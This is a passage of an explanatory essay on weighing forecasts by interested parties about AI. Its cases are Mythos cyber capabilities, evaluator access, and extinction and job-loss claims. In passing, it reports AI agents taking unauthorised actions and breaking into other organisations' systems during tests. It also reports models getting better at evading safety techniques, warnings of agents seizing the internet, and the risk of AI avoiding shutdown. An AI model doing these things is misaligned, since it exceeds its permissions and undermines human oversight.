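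AISI also estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete reliably. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend, so part of the leap Anthropic had called its own was shared by the industry's leading models.

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly protected company networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Wiblin's claim about almost any computer went well beyond this evidence.

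### Seven months ahead at one skill

In June 2026, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence. It distinguished finding a flaw in software from exploiting one, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard tests), most of which measure exploitation, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025.

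Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch called the improvement in exploitation a major advance. It said others had missed it because some had tested the early version of Mythos, and because several of the older benchmarks had become so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

Developers still have some influence on Epoch's index, because some of the scores came from their own reports. Of the four benchmarks that contributed most to Mythos's lead, one was Anthropic's and three came from outside the company, so Anthropic's choice of test is unlikely to explain the whole result.

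Epoch had a weaker measure of the other skill, finding flaws, because the best models had nearly maxed out every benchmark for it. It looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had reported. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given away up to $100 million of computing, and OpenAI had started a similar programme. Companies that spend more on searching may find many more flaws even if the model is no better, so Epoch couldn't tell how much of the rise came from Mythos's skill.

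The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with Mozilla's Firefox browser. Wiblin estimated that Mozilla fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025, and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, after it started using new search tools with Opus 4.6. In April it fixed 423, of which it credited 271 to Mythos. Both the tools and the model seem to have helped, but the figures don't show how many flaws Opus 4.6 would have found if Mozilla had used it as heavily as Mythos.

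The curl project, which makes a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, had a very different experience. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), lead developer Stenberg writes that the scan listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, of low severity, and judged that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos mainly marketing and saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier AI tools.

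Stenberg had no competing product to sell, which makes this testimony more useful than AISLE's. But curl was an unusually hard test because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg acknowledged that those tools had found the easy bugs first. The team didn't test whether Mythos could exploit flaws.

Epoch inferred from the curl result that earlier tools had already found nearly every flaw that Mythos could find. AISLE later reported six more confirmed flaws in curl that Mythos had missed, so the earlier tools hadn't found everything. AISLE has an interest in this comparison, but its claim is easy to check because the curl project publishes its security flaws.

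### Why the answer wasn't a midpoint

If a forecaster in April had taken "leap" to mean seven months ahead of the trend and "hype" to mean no lead, the midpoint would have been three and a half months. That is half of Epoch's estimate for exploiting flaws, though just inside its 90% interval. No measurement would have supported it as an estimate for finding flaws. Averaging would have combined two different skills into one number, much as an average airbag price combined estimates for small and large production runs.

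The sceptics had mostly tested the ability to find flaws, and some had tested the weaker version of the model, while Anthropic's strongest evidence was about exploiting flaws. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that exploitation had concerned them most in internal testing. This wasn't obvious from the April announcement, which opened with the thousands of flaws that Mythos had found. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, interpreted Anthropic's evidence as showing that finding unknown flaws was the most significant advance.

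Both sides may have been sincere in April. A forecaster could have clarified their claims at the time by asking each side which skill it meant, which version it had tested and how much computing power it had used. The answers would have shown that Anthropic was largely right about exploitation and that nobody yet knew how much better Mythos was at finding flaws.

### Two readings of one ledger

The dispute continued after the data was published, because each side counted it differently. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software, and anyone may reuse the data. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings and software maintainers had fixed only 217, which VulnCheck called "a staggering failure".

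Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's own dashboard. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 findings to maintainers, and it counted 629 as fixed because it included flaws that maintainers had repaired without answering its report. The share of flaws fixed is 0.6% or 12%, depending on the choice of figures. Neither percentage measures the model's skill very well, since both depend on how much time people have to review and fix flaws. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its staff could review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws.

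The most flattering figure in Anthropic's ledger is a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, but this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked, or 17% of the total. It also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. Curl's maintainers had judged 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's later scanning service and accepted six (24%) as security flaws, all of low severity. Curl is a single, heavily tested project, so it isn't a fair sample.

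VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and Cornelißen's site runs a smaller scanning service. Their interests matter less here because readers can check both sets of figures against the ledger. The two disagree about what to divide by, and the right choice depends on what a forecaster wants to predict. Predicting how many flaws maintainers will fix requires the number reported, while judging how good the model is requires a fair test against other models on the same budget.

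### Dated forecasts by leaders and sceptics

Forecasts with a date and a measurable outcome can be scored, whereas people can argue indefinitely about whether a model is impressive. The table lists three such forecasts by company leaders and three by people who doubted that AI would meet others' expectations.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020; a small service opened in June 2025 |
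| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2025 | An OpenAI model might be the world's best competitive programmer by the end of 2025 | Mostly right |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong for the software industry as a whole |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | January 2022 | A model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong within about a year |
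| Bryan Caplan, economist | January 2023 | No AI would get A grades on five of six of his exams by January 2029 | GPT-4 got an A on one of them in March 2023 |
| Gary Marcus | March 2024 | No GPT-5, or a disappointing one, by the end of 2024 | Right; GPT-5 came out in August 2025 |

Musk's forecast had a clear financial payoff, since Tesla raised more than $2 billion from investors the following month. Altman's was self-serving too, but in September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. Two months earlier, a human programmer had beaten OpenAI's entry in a different kind of contest, so the claim to be "the world's best" is still debatable.

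Amodei's forecast is harder to score because it didn't specify whose code. In October 2025 Amodei said it had come true inside Anthropic. That month Google reported that AI was generating about half of its new code. Google also sells AI coding tools, so it had no reason to understate the share, and most software companies were probably further behind. The forecast therefore missed its deadline for the industry as a whole. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei was much closer on the direction than on the date.

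The sceptics' errors tended to go the other way. Caplan, who had a strong record of winning public bets, bet $500 after an AI model got a D on one of his exams. A later model's A doesn't settle the bet, but it came almost six years before the deadline. Marcus did better by forecasting only nine months ahead. But his wider claim that 2024 would bring no massive advance is debatable, because OpenAI previewed o3, a much stronger reasoning model, that December.

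Six well-remembered forecasts are not a fair sample of either side's record, but they show why taking the midpoint between opposing claims works badly for dates. If one side says "within six months" and the other says "never", the truth almost certainly lies in that range, but the range has no midpoint and is no use for planning.

A simpler method did well at forecasting how soon abilities like those of Mythos would spread. In spring 2026, IAPS added seven months, an estimate of how far Chinese AI models were behind American ones, to the date of the Mythos announcement. It concluded that America's adversaries could have a comparable model by November 2026 or sooner. In October, Epoch AI estimated that in cybersecurity, the best freely downloadable models were six to seven months behind the leading ones. That put them level with the leading models of March or April, around when Anthropic announced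 Mythos. Epoch's estimate isn't a direct comparison with Mythos, but it suggests that the forecast was about right.

### Forecasters with no product to sell

A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, provides a better test of people without a commercial interest. Its 169 participants were 89 "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts. Some of the experts worked on AI, but the institute rewarded accuracy, and few participants could profit by exaggerating. In 2025 the institute compared their forecasts with what AI had achieved by the middle of that year.

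| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

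On average, superforecasters gave these results a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. A single mistake about the general pace of progress could explain all four misses, so they shouldn't count as four separate failures. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have corrected this shared error. It would have given 17%, which is worse than the experts' own figure.

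A later study by the institute found a larger forecasting error. Around the start of 2025, it asked specialists in biology and superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030. The institute and the test's developers later found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team.

In 2025 the institute also set up a panel of several hundred experts to answer questions about AI repeatedly over several years. The typical panelist expected less progress than the leaders of the main AI companies did, and more than the public did. The typical panelist also saw a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions set in 2000. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved using AI in November 2026,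 about a year after the panel published that forecast. A single result can't show that 60% was a bad estimate, but the experts expected it to take longer.

Progress therefore came sooner than most of the disinterested forecasters and several sceptics had expected, though Musk and Amodei both expected things sooner than they happened. Company leaders may have done better on the general pace of progress because they had seen results that outsiders hadn't. As with the carmakers, a developer's position gives it both inside knowledge and a reason to exaggerate, so a forecaster who ignores developers because of their interest also loses what they know. It is more useful to bring in people who can see the same evidence and have no reason to exaggerate it.

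### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers depended heavily on the developers they were checking. IAPS noted that most evaluations of AI cyber abilities, including those of Mythos, rested mainly on what developers reported. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it valued independent assessments as a way to confirm or add to its safety claims. But when METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account.

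METR saw private evidence when it checked Anthropic's claims about AI systems that automate research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared five passages omitted from the public version of its report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on this evidence so that readers would know which conclusions they couldn't check themselves.

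A developer can also refuse access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI did not get to test one of Anthropic's newer models before its release. Anthropic had earlier paused some outside cyber evaluations after AI agents in an AISI test took unauthorised actions on a real software project. Safety may be a good reason for a pause, but forecasters still lose an independent measurement.

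Both companies have since given independent evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

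These arrangements should make a false claim riskier, because somebody who has seen the internal results can now contradict the claim in public. Hiding an unfavourable test also becomes riskier. In the Mythos dispute, an embedded evaluator could have said which version AISI had received and how much computing Anthropic had used to find the thousands of flaws. Epoch couldn't measure the improvement in finding flaws mainly because the spending figures were missing.

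The protection has gaps. Six people can't examine every claim a company makes, and Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors work only within an agreed scope, so their presence doesn't support claims outside it. Bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas each of these companies set up its own arrangement. A forecaster should therefore check whether the evaluators examined the claim, and whether a redaction removed a figure the forecast needs.

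Delays matter too, because models change quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 9 June 2026, so a report on Mythos Preview published three months after that model's announcement would have described a system the company had already replaced.

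## AI risk claims and the interests behind them

Outsiders could test Mythos's capabilities, but nobody can test whether AI will kill everyone. That question became a public dispute in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI do what people intend, kept his job but agreed with him, and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%.

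On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. He warned that, without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could become able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk quickly agreed (CNA, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, 2026).

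Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called worries about AI risk "made up". Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes him putting the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that Huang had recently advised companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award for helping to invent modern AI, says he isn't worried either. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reports that supporters of open models, which anyone can download, were much less keen on a slowdown than the leading Western developers.

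The estimates in this dispute don't all describe the same event.

| Who | Probability | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | 0% | The end of the world | 2030 |
| Amodei | 10–25% | AI destroys humanity | None given |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–50% | AI destroys humanity | None given |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | About 50% | "Doom" | Shortly after AI reaches human level |
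| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | About 80% | AI kills everyone | None given |

Huang and Amodei could both be right if the danger comes after 2030. Averaging their figures would combine a four-year forecast with one that has no end date.

### Who gains from fear of AI

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and raised $81.3 billion in November. OpenAI was considering its own offering. Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, sells chips to the AI industry. LeCun runs an AI company worth about $3 billion. All of them have a lot of money at stake, but what each wants the public to believe is less clear than it was with the carmakers, who plainly wanted regulators to expect airbags to be expensive.

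| Party | How public fear of AI could help | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Buyers and investors may think the products are powerful, and strict rules may shut out smaller rivals | Customers may hesitate, and governments may restrict sales |
| Nvidia | Companies may buy chips to monitor and secure their AI systems | Slower development means fewer chips sold |
| LeCun's company | It works on a different kind of AI, which it could present as safer | New rules may apply to it too |
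| Developers of open models | Little | Governments may stop them releasing models |

Only the last row has a clear direction. Regulation could help Anthropic because a large company can easily absorb the cost. A safety rule that cost every developer $100 million would take 0.6% of Anthropic's $16.8 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it would bankrupt most start-ups.

A slowdown could also be very expensive for Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) notes that some of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, so asking for a slowdown that rivals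 probably won't accept costs the company little money.

Nvidia's interest is mixed too. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, writes that Nvidia sells more chips when AI development runs at full speed, but that more spending on protection against rogue AI agents would also sell chips. In late September, Nvidia released software for controlling agents. One of its executives said the software could have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nvidia therefore gains most if people think AI agents misbehave but engineers can control them, which is close to what Huang says.

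Anthropic may also do best with a moderate estimate. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the programmer and cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin writes that it seems strange for people who think AI could soon destroy the world to be building it at full speed. The usual answer is that someone less careful would otherwise build it first, but this works only if the probability of disaster is moderate. If the risk were near zero, the world wouldn't need an especially careful developer, and if it were near 100%, no developer would be careful enough. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% suits this argument, though that doesn't show he chose it for that reason.

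### Is the warning a sales pitch?

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Serazio reasons that investors who pay record prices for AI companies want to own the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end the human race. In March 2023, prominent people called for a pause in AI development, and investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI.

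The timing is weak evidence, because AI also became far more capable over those years. Serazio's own research on more than seventy AI commercials found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If marketers thought that danger sold AI to the public, some would presumably have used it. Investors may react differently, since a product that frightens consumers could still impress investors.

Richard Seymour makes a related case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say but thinks they are wrong. In his view, a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, so stories about AI scheming to protect its goals mistake a description of its behaviour for its cause.

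This argument is about the risk itself, so it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. But a faulty thermostat can overheat a house without having goals, and an AI agent could do harm in the same way. Leigh Phillips replied the next day, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), that the industry exaggerates but the dangers are real.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest reply to the sales-pitch argument in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He rejects three supposed motives for AI risk claims: promoting the product, distracting people from AI's present harms and persuading governments to ban smaller competitors.

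Experts outside the AI companies also worry about the technology. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio, a fellow pioneer who worked at a university, began campaigning the same year. Alexander also cites a large survey of AI researchers, most of them academics. This is good evidence that people can fear AI without having a financial stake in it, but it doesn't show that outsiders are as worried as company employees, because that would require employees to have answered the same survey.

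Many of the best-known people worried about AI risk also aren't independent of each other. Christiano and Amodei worked together at OpenAI and co-wrote a paper on AI safety. Alexander has written forecasts with Kokotajlo. As with Clemen and Winkler's dependent sources, their agreement counts for less than their number suggests. Hinton's and Bengio's views add more because they came to the subject separately.

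Some sceptics also do not own an AI company. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that AI has real dangers but argues that warnings of doom may do more harm than good (Pinker 2026, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*).

**Amodei and Altman said the same things before they had AI companies.** Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in a blog post in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed. This is strong evidence against Ball's argument in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the extinction story. Alexander's test should apply to both sides, though. LeCun dismissed these fears for years before he founded his company, so his stake in it can't be the original cause of his view.

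The argument does not account for a selection effect. Suppose many people with different opinions try to start AI companies, and investors and engineers prefer founders who think AI will change everything. The founders who succeed will be sincere, but their views will be more extreme than those of the founders who failed. Knowing that someone has long held a belief also does little to explain why they repeat it more loudly in a particular month. Amodei's call for a slowdown came two months before Anthropic's share sale, but it also came days after Coxon's resignation and during a year of rapid progress.

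Some evidence suggests that exaggerating AI risk would be a bad way for an AI company to make money. A company that tells customers its product may be uncontrollable gives them a reason to buy something else and governments a reason to intervene. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, which shows how much a political dispute can hurt a company's business. But that dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, such as mass surveillance, not about its warnings.

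Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). This doesn't show whether the warnings raised or lowered the price, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them. Even if the warnings lowered the price, they could have been meant as marketing, since companies often make bad marketing decisions.

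Together, Alexander's arguments make a plot very unlikely. They don't show that the warnings are accurate, or that money has no effect on which sincere beliefs a company publicises.

### When there is no bracket

If the leaders of AI companies overstate the danger and Nvidia understates it, the probability that someone with all the evidence and no stake in the answer would give should lie between their figures. Huang's 0% can't be too high, so the range from 0% to 25% contains that probability unless Amodei is biased towards understating the danger and his highest estimate, 25%, is too low.

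Suppose company leaders' public estimates of the danger are too high 80% of the time if their interests lead them to exaggerate it, and 20% of the time if their interests lead them to play it down. The range between the two sides' claims would then contain the right figure 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. A forecaster who thinks the two cases are equally likely should expect the range to contain the right figure about half the time, and so has no reason to expect the answer to lie between the two claims.

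For the same reason, a forecaster can't correct Amodei's estimate by subtracting a bias. The forecaster can only give it less weight, as investors do with a manager's claims when they don't know the manager's motives.

### People with less money at stake

In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. This wording would also cover a world in which humans survive but permanently lose control.

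The people who answer such a survey may also differ from those who ignore it. In the team's 2023 survey, about 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance varied from 38% to 51% with the wording of the question. If half of the 15% gave such an answer, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 8% to 93%. The extremes are unlikely, but the survey results don't exclude them. Academics have interests too, since research grants grow when the public thinks a field is important.

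People's sincerity is more convincing when they give up money to speak. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions. Their claims are hard to explain as advertising because they went against their own financial interests.

Resignations over AI risk are a poor sample of what employees think. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and one in a thousand finds the risk intolerable. Four people resign, and newspapers interview them but not the 3,996 who stay. An employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated has no reason to give up shares to say so. Some of those who leave later run organisations that depend on concern about AI, which may give them a new interest in promoting that concern.

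The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people without a commercial stake disagree about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 22 people, some worried and some sceptical, to discuss the evidence and look for questions that would change their minds. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

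The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the study can't show which view is more common among experts. It does show that people disagree even without money at stake. The worried group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics', though neither group was selling AI models or chips. Profit from fear can therefore explain only part of the dispute.

Splitting the difference between 20% and 0.12% doesn't give one clear answer either. The simple average is about 10%. The geometric mean, which is the midpoint when distance is measured by ratios, is about 1.5%, less than a sixth of the simple average.

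The two groups disagreed less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Much of their disagreement about this century may therefore be over how soon AI could become dangerous. That is a reason to doubt the 0.12%, because superforecasters in the institute's earlier tournament had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

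### What Anthropic told investors

Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so Anthropic's prospectus should be more reliable than a speech. The State of AI made this point before Anthropic filed the prospectus, noting that warnings about extinction had until then had few consequences for Anthropic. In the published prospectus, Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

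Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills counts 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public.

The length of a company's list of risks is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. Investors can sue over a risk that the company left out, but they have little reason to sue over one that it listed and that never happened, so lawyers include nearly everything. Saying that a harm "could" occur also commits the company to very little, because the statement is true whether the chance is 1% or 25%.

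At the same time, the company was trying to sell shares. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, mentions extinction only briefly and makes Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. Yet the founders' letter to shareholders presents avoiding AI's dangers as one of the main reasons the company exists. In writing the document, the company therefore had a legal reason to list dangers, a commercial reason to soften them and a marketing reason to mention them, and nobody can tell from the text which influenced it most.

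Anthropic's specific admissions are more useful because they could put off customers, and outsiders with access could check them. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

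A prospectus also covers only what might hurt shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's contains little about the risks to everyone else. If AI put a million people out of work and Anthropic's profits rose, the company would have to mention the job losses only if it expected a backlash. A forecaster who used the prospectus as a list of AI's dangers would miss the harms to other people.

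### Claims about job losses

Amodei said that AI agents might be able to take over the internet unless companies acted. The deadline for that warning should fall between March and September 2027, but it will be hard to score. If no takeover happens, he can credit the safeguards and Huang can say that the danger never existed. A clearer forecast would include a specific test, such as whether a government institute will report by a given date that AI agents took control of most of a large simulated network.

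The claims about jobs are easier to check. In May 2025, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reports that he repeated the figures in 2026 and added that the economy could grow by 5–10% a year. Huang called it "ridiculous" to think AI would wipe out half of all jobs, and said people who make such claims confuse jobs with tasks.

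Huang rejected a claim that Amodei hadn't made. Amodei's claim was about half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which is a small fraction of all jobs, so both men could be right. Huang also gave no figure of his own, so a forecaster has only Amodei's number to work with.

US unemployment was 4.2% when Amodei first made the forecast and 4.4% in December 2025. A rate of 10% would mean nearly 10 million more unemployed Americans. The rate has reached 10% only three times since the Second World War, during the recessions of the early 1980s and 2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it hasn't failed, but the early figures were much closer to Huang's view.

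The part about entry-level jobs has more support. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in August 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since late 2022. That is about a quarter of a 50% fall. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology may explain some of it. In October 2025, researchers at Yale found no clear disruption to the labour market as a whole.

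No official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs, so Amodei and Huang could argue in 2030 about whether half of them had disappeared. They could avoid this by agreeing on a measure now, such as the Stanford one. It is again unclear which way Amodei's interest would bias his forecast. A forecast of mass job losses leads employers to expect savings on wages, but it also turns workers and politicians against the company that makes it.

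### A probability that nobody can score

A forecaster's calibration can be measured only over many events. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record it, so anyone scoring these forecasts will see only that it has not happened yet.

Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, which rewards low estimates whether or not they are justified. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If humanity survives, Huang's forecast of 0% gets a perfect score of 0, a forecast of 10% gets 0.01 and Kokotajlo's 80% gets 0.64. The 0% forecast would score best even if the true risk had been 50%.

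Survival also provides little evidence about the risk. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that the risk of catastrophe over the next ten years is 10%, spread evenly, and a 50% chance that it is zero. After five safe years, the chance that the 10% figure was right should fall only to 49%, and after ten, to 47%. A decade without a catastrophe would hardly affect the dispute between Hubinger and a sceptic.

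Forecasters can be scored on other questions, and someone who is well calibrated about elections and AI benchmarks deserves more trust. But those questions have frequent outcomes to learn from, and nobody knows how well the skill carries over to an unprecedented event.

A bet can put money behind a claim about extinction only if the sceptic pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn about AI. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. This is effectively a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone with no fear of AI might accept the same terms just to have the money, so the bet is weak evidence of how worried Yudkowsky was.

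The remaining option is to score predictions about the steps that would have to come before a catastrophe. The participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about one point of the 20-point gap between the two groups.
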